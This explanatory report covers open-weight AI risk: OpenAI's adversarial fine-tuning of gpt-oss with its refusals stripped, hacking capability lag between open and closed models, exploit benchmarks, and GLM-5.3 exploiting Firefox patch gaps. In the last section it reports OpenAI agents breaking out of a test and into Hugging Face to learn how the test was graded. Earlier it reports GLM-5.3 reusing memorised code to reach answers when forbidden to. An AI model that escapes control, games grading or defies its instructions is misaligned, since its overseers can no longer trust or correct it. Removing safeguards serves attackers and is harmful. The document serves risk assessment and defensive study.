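| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1) | 32.2 | 36.4 |

The paper's text puts the fully trained gpt-oss one point ahead of o3 on tacit knowledge, but the table and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) both put o3 ahead. Either way, the two models scored about the same on that test.

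Removing the refusals made by far the largest difference. The released model scored zero on the free-response test only because it declined to answer, and it scored 62.5% once it stopped refusing. The browser then added 8.4 points on tacit knowledge. The specialised biology training, the stage that needed expert data, added between 0.3 and 4.6 points, so an attacker could have got most of the benefit without that training.

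The training helped gpt-oss least on ProtocolQA, the test where it was weakest. After practising on protocols with planted errors, the model gained 2.6 points, which could easily be noise on a test of 108 questions. It remained far below the experts on ProtocolQA, but on the free-response test it scored more than three times the expert baseline. The models of 2025 were much better at writing about biological threats than at working out why an experiment had failed.

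SecureBio ran four further tests, including the text-only part of its Virology Capabilities Test. On average, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than a version of DeepSeek R1 with a browser. SecureBio also questioned the model by hand, and judged that it was less reliable than o3 and had less depth.

OpenAI had filtered hazardous text out of the original training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. To see whether the halving mattered, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets. The two did about equally well in biology, so the halving seems to have had little effect. The researchers suggest that, for the same reason, an attacker might gain little by training the model on more biology text, but they did not test this.

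### Why hacking scores barely moved

For hacking, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. These are competition puzzles in which the player breaks a deliberately weak program or code to obtain a hidden string of text, the flag. The model worked as an agent. It ran commands in a terminal with standard security tools and used the output to choose its next step. It could also browse the web, but the researchers blocked sites that contained solutions.

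The researchers kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. They also tested the model on five simulated computer networks, where it had to carry out a sequence of steps as a real intruder would.

Training raised the score on the professional challenges by less than the margin of error and left it three points below o3's. None of the models broke into any of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI reports in the model card that they also failed with hints, although the paper implies that they sometimes succeeded.

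The two changes that had helped most in biology helped little in the hacking tests. The original gpt-oss never refused a task in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. It might still have refused an openly criminal request, but an attacker can often present a task as a puzzle or a security check. Even after training, the model didn't try to use the browser in 74% of cases, and it found something useful in only 4%.

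Most of the failures the researchers saw had little to do with security. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, ignored hints, and abandoned promising approaches. It already had extensive general training as an agent, and training on a few hundred puzzles did not fix these problems. Other methods, such as training it on another model's successful solutions, raised its score by no more than four points.

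Attackers can also simply try again. OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts worked, and it estimated the effect of further attempts with this formula:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here k is the number of attempts, p is the chance that a single attempt works, and α measures how independent the attempts are. If p is 5% and the attempts are fully independent (α = 1), the chance that at least one of twelve attempts works is 46%. If the model keeps making similar mistakes, so that α is 0.5, that chance falls to 16%.

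The researchers fitted this curve to the real scores and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They think a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when using private machines to search open-source code for flaws. Hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably expose the attacker.

The hacking results have probably become outdated faster than the biology results. If the main obstacles were poor time management and clumsy tool use, then making a model a better general agent also makes it better at hacking, even without security training. Open-weight models have become much better agents since August 2025.

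### OpenAI's case for release

OpenAI argued that gpt-oss was not dangerous enough in absolute terms to withhold. Even after hostile training, it generally scored below o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High in both domains. An internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained gpt-oss did not reach High either. OpenAI also argued that the marginal risk was small, since other open-weight models came close to gpt-oss on most biology tests. The version of the paper for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, concludes that "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited".

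The absolute argument depends on where the High threshold lies, which OpenAI has not published. METR describes o3 as close to the threshold. o3 had beaten the experts on three of the four biology tests OpenAI used at the time, so the fourth, ProtocolQA, was unusually important. One outside reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that no other test gave the same information.

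METR also asked for clear criteria. OpenAI first said that it makes a holistic judgement, and later that it had set internal thresholds in advance, which it did not share. METR considered five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented, and the one on criteria only partly addressed. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, but says this did not change its conclusions.

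The exact threshold may not have mattered for gpt-oss, which scored 28.2% on ProtocolQA, well below even the median expert's 42%. Keeping the threshold secret matters more for a stronger model, whose score might fall between two plausible thresholds.

An experiment like this also shows only the minimum a model can score. OpenAI's researchers name several reasons a real attacker might do better. Their training sets were small and contained no newly discovered flaws in real software. Their agents used simple tools, and other teams had improved results by having one agent delegate work to others. Such tools keep improving after a model's release, and anyone with a downloaded copy can add them at any time. The improvement on tacit knowledge from adding a browser gives some idea of how much one tool can help.

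A score equal to o3's does not mean equal risk, either, because o3 stayed under OpenAI's control. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for the real tasks. The researchers say a poor result on the hacking tests is strong evidence that a model lacks necessary skills, but a good result does not prove that it is dangerous. Good results in biology call for the same caution, because novices in the Active Site trial gained much less from models than the models' test scores had suggested.

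OpenAI's conclusions do not extend to nuclear weapons. Neither the paper nor the model card reports testing the model on nuclear weapons, although the training data was filtered for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) content. OpenAI's framework tracks three categories of risk, and none of them covers nuclear weapons. The categories are biological and chemical risks, hacking, and AI self-improvement. All the reported tests in the biological and chemical category concern biology.

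### A baseline that rises with each release

The comparison with other open-weight models favoured gpt-oss. OpenAI did not retrain the other models or give them a browser, apart from testing a commercial service thought to run on DeepSeek R1. They might have scored higher with retraining and a browser, so gpt-oss's lead was probably smaller than it looked. This strengthens OpenAI's argument about marginal risk, but it leaves the worst case for those other models, which were already public, unknown.

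However, gpt-oss led by more on the tests where experts still beat the models. The retrained version was 4.4 points ahead of the best rival on ProtocolQA and 7.3 points ahead on TroubleshootingBench, where even the version OpenAI released had a statistically significant lead. gpt-oss was also easier to run. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters. The researchers acknowledge that they compared only test scores, which leave out such differences.

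The baseline also changed during the study. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, then added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out partway through. On tacit knowledge, the retrained gpt-oss was 7 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 but only 1.1 points ahead of Kimi K2. The release of Kimi K2 had therefore reduced gpt-oss's marginal risk on that measure within weeks.

This way of counting makes sense for a single decision. Holding back a model that is no better than one already available prevents little misuse and deprives legitimate users of the benefits. But small increases add up over many releases, as Tse and colleagues warned. On ProtocolQA, the best rival scored 23.8%, gpt-oss scored 4.4 points higher, and the expert baseline was 54%. Seven successive gains of 4.4 points would be enough to go from the rival's score to the expert baseline.

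A fixed baseline would avoid this. Developers could compare each new model with what was available on a set date, or refuse to exceed an absolute limit however capable existing models are. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* recommends considering absolute risk for this reason, warning that a series of releases could reach a high level of danger "even without any clear step change improvements". OpenAI applied an absolute limit to gpt-oss, but outsiders haven't seen the limit, so they can't check it, and it binds only OpenAI. Once any developer publishes a model above the limit, a purely marginal test lets all the others release equally risky models.

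### Comparable tests of other models

The gpt-oss scores date from mid-2025 and should not be used as estimates for newer models. The researchers expected that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

Among the developers releasing open-weight models in 2026, Thinking Machines has published tests that partly match OpenAI's experiment. It tested Inkling with the refusals trained away, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in one stage, but it drew a single conclusion for CBRN and hacking, so readers cannot compare the domains. Reflection AI reports on the domains separately for Beam, but the refusal rate it gives is only for the unmodified model.

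Outside researchers can do some of this work too, since they have the weights. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues published software that compares a model's dangerous abilities before and after someone removes its safeguards. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters on biochemical and hacking tasks. The difference grew with model size, so testing only the released version misses more of the danger in larger models.

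## How close open-weight models are to the best closed models at hacking

When OpenAI tested gpt-oss in mid-2025, neither it nor any of the closed models in the comparison could break into a simulated network without hints. By December 2026, an open-weight model had done so several times, on a network whose machines ran antivirus software. Closed models are still ahead, but open-weight models eventually match them, and the delay is called the capability lag. Most of the recent estimates of this lag fall between four and seven months, with much of the variation due to differences in how testers count.

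### Stages of an attack and the tests for them

An attacker usually starts by finding a flaw in software, a mistake that lets someone make the program misbehave, and then builds an exploit that uses the flaw. One exploit may give only a small advantage, such as reading part of the program's memory, so attackers often chain several together until they control the machine. From there they move through the network towards the data or systems they want.

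Claude Mythos Preview worried Anthropic most because it could both build the parts of an exploit and combine them into a complete attack, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which had early access, also saw the model turn minor flaws into serious exploits.

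CyberGym tests the first stage. In each of its 1,507 tasks, a model reviews code, identifies a flaw and confirms that the flaw is real, according to Baptista and Chen (2026) for Reuters. The testers already know the flaws, so a high score is only indirect evidence that a model can discover new ones. According to CyberGym's creators, cited in *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks* (2026), 759 crashes yielded only nine confirmed new flaws after people checked them by hand.

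ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests how well models build exploits for 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for up to 16 abilities. The lowest include reproducing a crash, and the highest is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. A model can therefore earn a middling score without ever taking control of a machine.

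Capture-the-flag puzzles, which OpenAI used to evaluate gpt-oss, each test a single skill, such as breaking codes or attacking websites. Cyber ranges test whether a model can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network, starting with access to one point and working its way to a goal.

### Calculating a lag

In July 2026 AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail at hacking. The calculation is a subtraction:

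lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the first closed model that did as well

AISI tested Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, on 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each. It did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at all four levels of difficulty, which gives a lag of four months. The easiest 18 tasks suit someone with a technical background and little knowledge of security, and the hardest eight require more than ten years of experience.

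AISI also ran GLM-5.2 ten times on The Last Ones, a cyber range that requires a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, so the lag on this test was just under seven months.

Small differences in reliability matter more in long attacks than in narrow tasks. Suppose two models each attempt a 32-step attack, with one try per step and the same chance of success at every step. A model that succeeds 99% of the time per step would finish 72% of its attacks (0.99³²), while one that succeeds 95% of the time would finish only 19%, though the two would score almost the same on a test of single steps. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can usually retry, so these figures are only illustrative. AISI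 gives its range result less weight than its narrow-task results because it has fewer ranges. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it fails to keep track of a long plan.

DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, was five months behind on the narrow tasks. On the range, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not the strongest closed model even then. Its lag there must therefore have been longer than seven months, so AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

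The open-weight models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Claude, but the extra attempts help only if they fail for different reasons.

### A short lag and a large difference in scores

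The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, found the same four-month gap for GLM-5.2 using a different method. It combined results from several hacking tests using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. On CAISI's scale, a model that is 400 points stronger has ten times the odds of solving a task, so a 20% chance would become 71%. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) again placed the model level with Opus 4.6.

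Its scores on individual tests look much less close:

| CAISI's results, % | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (capture-the-flag) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, although Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months earlier. This result and the four-month lag can both be right, because closed models had leapt ahead in the spring. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported an especially large improvement on multi-step attacks. A leap widens the difference in scores immediately, but the lag in months grows only if open-weight models then take longer than usual to catch up. In July nobody knew whether they would, and AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict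 this.

The next open-weight model closed only part of the gap. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the two governments' institutes tested it together before its weights were public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the top American models averaged 76.2%.

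The gap is wider in the detailed results. Kimi K3 could do much of the preparatory work on the 41 flaws, but it never achieved arbitrary code execution, which would give an attacker control of the machine. The strongest closed models achieved it on 20 of the flaws on average. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the range once in ten attempts, while the best closed models had completed it six or seven times.

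### GLM-5.3 learns to build exploits

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the model's weights two weeks later. The table shows some of the results from its model card. ExploitGym is a set of 869 exploit-building tasks.

| Z.AI's results | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, % | 77.2 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 78.1 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench, % | 24.4 | 32.2 | 54.4 | 40.0 | 76.5 |
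| ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours | 39 | 70 | 130 | 120 | 293 |

All five models score within eight points of each other on CyberGym, so the test no longer distinguishes them well. Reuters reported Z.AI's comparison with Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model of June 2026, as 84.5% to 83.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance on a test of this size. The best open-weight models have more or less caught up at working with known flaws. The closed models are still better at building exploits. Mythos 5 scored 78.0% on ExploitBench, well above GLM-5.3, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than twice as many ExploitGym tasks.

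GLM-5.3 was nevertheless a large advance on GLM-5.2. Z.AI kept the existing base model and made every gain through post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from its main body of text. Axios reports in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that Z.AI deliberately had the model practise security tasks in controlled environments, though the company calls the hacking ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected.

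The gpt-oss experiment, in which training on a few hundred puzzles barely raised the hacking score, may understate how much a developer can improve a model. Z.AI more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score within about two months. It knew its own model and probably had far more computing power and training material than most attackers could assemble. But even a good test of GLM-5.2 in June would have greatly underestimated what a capable developer could get from the same base.

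Several outside groups checked the developer's own scores for GLM-5.3. CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model yet for hacking, about four months behind the leading American systems. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026).

Anthropic made a more direct comparison with its own model, Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports working browser exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) with GLM-5.3, against 56 (14%) with Mythos Preview. If the attempts were independent, a difference that small could easily arise by chance. Two months earlier, the best open-weight model had produced no complete exploits in the joint British and American test. The two tests were not identical, but Anthropic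 counted only finished exploits, so partial credit can't explain its result.

Irregular, an AI security firm, tested longer attacks in 13 scenarios that drew on real incidents. The model had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on each other, and recover when something failed. GLM-5.3 completed three scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In successful runs, it moved from a compromised application to internal services and coordinated work on several machines (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios, but its test differed from GLM-5.3's, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

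The near equality in Anthropic's test does not contradict the wide gap in Irregular's. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with a model from April, while Irregular compared it with a much more recent one. Anthropic also counted single exploits, while Irregular's scenarios required the model to sustain a whole attack. GLM-5.2 had also been weaker at sustaining attacks than at single exploits.

### Four months or seven

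In October, Epoch AI published an estimate that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the best closed models, which seems to conflict with CAISI's estimate of four months. Epoch AI combines several tests into a hacking version of its capabilities index. GLM-5.3 scores 160 on this index, between GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April) (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

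GLM-5.3 came out in August, four to five months after the March or April date of the closed models it matched. The gap is six to seven months if counted to October, when Epoch AI published. Both counts are legitimate. The first measures how long an open-weight model took to match a given closed model. The second measures the age of the closed equivalent of today's best open-weight model, so it grows by a month every month until someone releases a better open-weight model.

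Counting to the release of each open-weight model brings most of the estimates together:

| Open-weight model | Tester | Closed model or models it matched | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI, narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, range | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, combined tests | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
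| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | CAISI | leading US systems | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, combined tests | between GPT-5.4 (March) and GPT-5.5 (April) | 4 to 5 months |

Only the range result, which depends on a long attack, stands apart.

It is less clear whether open-weight models are closer to the best closed models in hacking than in overall ability. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was two months further behind overall than in hacking. CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) put that model about eight months behind overall, while AISI's narrow hacking tasks put it five months behind. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average general lag of four months since January 2026, which is shorter than its figure for hacking. Differences in how the lag is counted may explain part of this disagreement.

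The testers also have different interests. Z.AI gains customers from high scores. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview partly because it expected similar abilities to spread, so evidence that they have spread supports its policy. But it competes with Z.AI and gains nothing commercially by reporting that a rival's free model nearly equals its own. CAISI belongs to a government that treats Chinese AI as competition, and its reports compare Chinese models with American ones. These interests don't all favor the same result, yet the results agree fairly well. Z.AI's 54.4% on ExploitBench is close to the 57.2% CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic found the same two models close in its own test. I trust that agreement more than any single score.

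### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 24 October 2026 and published the weights in November. The company said it had deliberately reduced the model's offensive hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). But AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, on three new ranges. Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore launched about four months after Anthropic's model, and its weights were published about five months after. The five-month lag matters more for misuse, because Moonshot could monitor users and cut them off until it published the weights.

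The new ranges are harder than The Last Ones. One, Doing Life, simulates a small company that follows basic security guidance. Every machine runs real-time antivirus software, and weaker login methods are disabled. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both models used the same agent set-up, with standard security tools and no internet connection. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards and used Kimi K3.1 Pro as released. A successful run cost about $42.

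Kimi K3.1 Pro finished the Doing Life range in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, since three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Neither model finished the hardest range, Zero Energy, so completions there can't rank them either. For a small company, the ranking matters less than the finding that a downloadable model can sometimes complete an attack on a network with basic protections.

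AISI concludes that the lag has "broadly held" since July. Open-weight models have thus made the same leap that closed models made in the spring, after about the usual delay. Closed models have also improved since then. AISI notes that Mythos 5 is no longer Anthropic's most capable model, and in October Epoch AI's hacking index already scored Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 171, 11 points above GLM-5.3.

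### Where the tests can mislead

Most ranges are easier than real networks. The Last Ones has no defenders watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route to the goal. The model starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. Kimi K3 succeeded once, and AISI and CAISI concluded from this only that it could attack small, weakly defended systems when someone directed it and gave it that access. The antivirus software in Doing Life partly addresses these limitations, but software that blocks known attacks does not do the job of a security team, which notices intruders and responds to them.

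Scores also depend on the software used to run the model and how long the model is allowed to work. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July report, 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later and 24.4% in Z.AI's test, so a three-point difference between models tested separately means little. Z.AI ran GLM-5.3 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while CAISI rebuilt ExploitBench in a different testing framework.

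Time limits can matter much more. With two hours per ExploitGym task, GLM-5.3 solved 105 and Kimi K3 solved 36. With six hours, they solved 130 and 70. Z.AI adjusted the limits for how fast each model writes, assuming 115 tokens (short pieces of text) a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. At those speeds, GLM-5.3 could write roughly as much in two hours as Kimi K3 could in six, and comparing those results shrinks GLM-5.3's lead to 105 against 70. A patient attacker with cheap hardware would not care about the two-hour limit, though one in a hurry would.

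Some of the difference between two models' results may also come from how much was spent on testing them. The Decoder reports in *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* that one full ExploitBench test of Mythos Preview cost about $36,428, while GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's own coding agent for about $3,075.

Testers probably underestimate open-weight models somewhat. AISI did not tune its set-up to get the most out of them, and CAISI did not test versions retrained not to refuse requests. The companies that host open-weight models may also run them badly. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of general ability, suggests that this can make the lag look longer than it is. CAISI avoided the problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.AI's published scores.

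The same analysis also found that public benchmarks understated the gap between open and closed models, which was almost twice as large on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, or a model's training data may have included information about the answers. The effect seems smaller for hacking, at least for GLM-5.2, since AISI's own tasks and CAISI's mostly public ones both showed a four-month gap.

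Irregular nevertheless found that GLM-5.3 relied on memory in a separate set of tests, in which the firm planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. Code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Comparing a remembered original with an altered copy can expose a planted flaw, but it won't expose a real, undiscovered one, because the remembered version contains it too. The model repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when Irregular explicitly forbade it, and reached correct answers that way.

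Z.AI had tried to prevent cheating in its own tests by removing the records of past changes to the code and limiting which websites the model could reach. Neither measure stops a model from using code it has memorised. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so memorisation inflates the scores of both open and closed models and doesn't necessarily make the lag look smaller. But it makes a score on familiar open-source code a poor guide to how a model would handle a company's private software.

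### The time a lag gives defenders

AISI measures the lag because it gives defenders time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before anyone can download a model of similar ability. Anthropic tried this with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview from April 2026. Fasano and colleagues report that participants found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, so participants had less than five months before a roughly comparable open-weight model was available.

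Organisations outside the project had less time than that. They could install the fixes that participants produced, but they could not use Mythos Preview to test their own systems. If open-weight models lag four or five months behind a closed model, a defender who gets access to the closed model two months after its launch has only two or three months before they catch up.

Some attackers will take longer to gain these capabilities than the lag between closed and open-weight models suggests, because an open-weight model that matches a closed one on a test may still be too large to run on their own computers. AsiaOne describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a three-trillion-parameter-class model. That is about four times as many parameters as GLM-5.3 has, so it needs about four times the memory. Attackers can rent machines that can run it, though, and the organisations slowest to update their software may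 still be exposed when they do.

A flaw found within the window can still be exploited until the fix reaches users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to attack versions of Firefox with flaws that Mozilla had fixed in its public code but not yet on users' computers.

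## What attackers and defenders can do with open-weight hacking ability

The patch gap is the time between a security fix becoming public and its reaching users. Firefox has one because its source code is public, and Mozilla, which develops the browser, adds a security fix to that code before shipping the version that contains it. Mozilla describes the change as a routine improvement, but someone who recognises it as a security fix can work out the flaw and attack people who still run the old version. According to Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, an article for a Russian security news site, attackers have known this for decades, but the work used to require someone highly skilled and quick.

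### Six versions of Firefox

Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could replace that person. They gave the model the current version of Firefox, a few simple tools, and all the information that was public on the day Mozilla released that version. They told it to look for fixes that were in the code but not yet in the release. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* that the model then worked alone, picking out the changes that mattered for security and choosing which flaws to attack and how to combine them.

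The task was to build a web page that, when someone opens it, reads a file from their computer and sends the file to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything. An attacker could use such a page to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep someone logged in to a website.

GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 at hosting companies' prices for the model. Epoch allowed up to 48 hours per attempt, and the fastest success took about 12 hours.

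On the most recent versions of Firefox, a flaw from the public fixes was not enough to reach the file. Firefox handles web pages inside a sandbox, a process with limited access to the rest of the computer. Attackers therefore usually need one flaw to take over that process and another to get out of it, as Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains. In one of Epoch's attempts, GLM-5.3 used a newly fixed bug to read and change the browser's memory, but Firefox's other protections kept the model from reaching the file.

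The model got past such protections on the latest versions by using another, unpublished flaw, which it rediscovered independently in every attempt on those versions. Epoch reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Several of the six successes therefore depended on the same flaw, and at the end of October it was still unknown whether the method would work without it.

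The same approach failed on Google's Chrome, although Epoch spent around $100,000 trying, about a hundred times the cost of one success against Firefox. Ament and colleagues warn against treating this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They name Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released soon afterwards. A month earlier, Antipov (2026) had reported in *Китайцы выложили в открытый доступ карманную фабрику цифрового оружия* that AI built a complex chain of Chrome exploits for $20. The two results need not conflict, because a chain can be very cheap to build once someone knows which flaws to use, whereas Epoch's model had to find its own way into the current release.

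### What the set-up cost means for an unskilled attacker

Epoch designed the experiment to mimic an unsophisticated hacker with little money, but it spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total. The six successful attacks cost only about $6,000. Epoch spent the rest on preliminary tests and on building a realistic offline environment for the model to work in. The whole project cost an average of about $17,000 for each of the six versions.

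The researchers spent some of this money keeping later information away from the model. A criminal wouldn't need to do this, because they could attack the current version of Firefox with full use of the internet. But Epoch's staff also knew how to set up an AI agent and how to tell a promising run from a hopeless one. A beginner with $1,000 could probably run the finished system, but probably couldn't have built it.

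But the finished system is software, so one skilled person could share it with thousands of others. People already do this with open-weight models they have modified to remove refusals.

### Why speed matters

A simple subtraction gives the time an attacker has:

time left to attack = (days from public fix to installed update) − (days needed to build the exploit)

In the table, the two-day figure is Epoch's time limit. The other numbers are invented.

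| Days until the user has the fix | Time left if the exploit takes 21 days | Time left if it takes 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 3 days |
| 10 | none | 8 days |
| 60 | 39 days | 58 days |

Building exploits faster can let attackers target quickly updated software, such as a browser, before the update is installed. Attackers already had time to exploit devices that wait two months for an update, so the change there is mostly that more people can do it. Cornelißen reports that Epoch worries most about routers and phones, whose updates often take weeks or months.

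Keeping source code private gives less protection than it once did. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, a study of attacks on flaws that already have a fix, Claude Mythos Preview built eight complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows without seeing the source code. Each attack gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The model also built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes. Epoch has not tested whether open-weight models can do the same with Windows, but expects the threat to grow as those models improve.

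So a closed model could exploit the patch gap before GLM-5.3 could, though only for users Anthropic had chosen. Epoch ran its GLM-5.3 tests through hosting companies, including Z.AI itself, and none of them blocked or questioned the work. The researchers had described it as a security exercise, but a criminal could do the same.

Because of the patch gap, the capability lag also protects defenders less than it seems to. Once a fix is public, an open-weight model that is months behind at finding flaws can still use a flaw that a better model found. Antipov reports that Mozilla has seen signs of this with GLM-5.3, which could use some of the fixes for flaws that stronger models had discovered. Defenders with the best closed models may therefore be giving attackers clues whenever they publish a fix.

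To do harm with an exploit, an attacker still has to get people to visit the page, avoid detection, and turn the stolen files into money or access. In its study, Anthropic makes the same point about attacks of this kind in general, but adds that writing the exploit was historically the step most limited by scarce expertise. If a model can now do that step for $1,000, more of the attackers who fail will do so at the remaining steps, which ordinary criminals practise every day.

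### Attacks linked to a model

There is little public evidence of criminals or states using open-weight models, and most of it concerns old models. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware called LameHug, which it linked with moderate confidence to the Russian state group APT28. The malware asked Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for commands to collect documents from infected computers, then ran them. The model added little, because a programmer could have written those commands into the malware in advance.

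A month earlier, the security firm Cato Networks had examined two versions of WormGPT, a chatbot that criminals sell to one another. One appeared to run on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and the other on Grok, which xAI offered as a service. Sellers were therefore making money from both kinds of model, but these sales are not evidence that any buyer carried out a successful attack.

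Cases involving closed models are better documented and more serious than those involving open-weight models. In 2025 Anthropic reported that an extortionist had used Claude against at least 17 organisations and that a Chinese state group had used it against about 30 targets. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got access to the internet during a test and broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. According to Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, the agents were trying to find out how the test was graded. This was a failure of control rather than misuse, because nobody had told the agents to attack the company, but it showed that current models can break into a real business.

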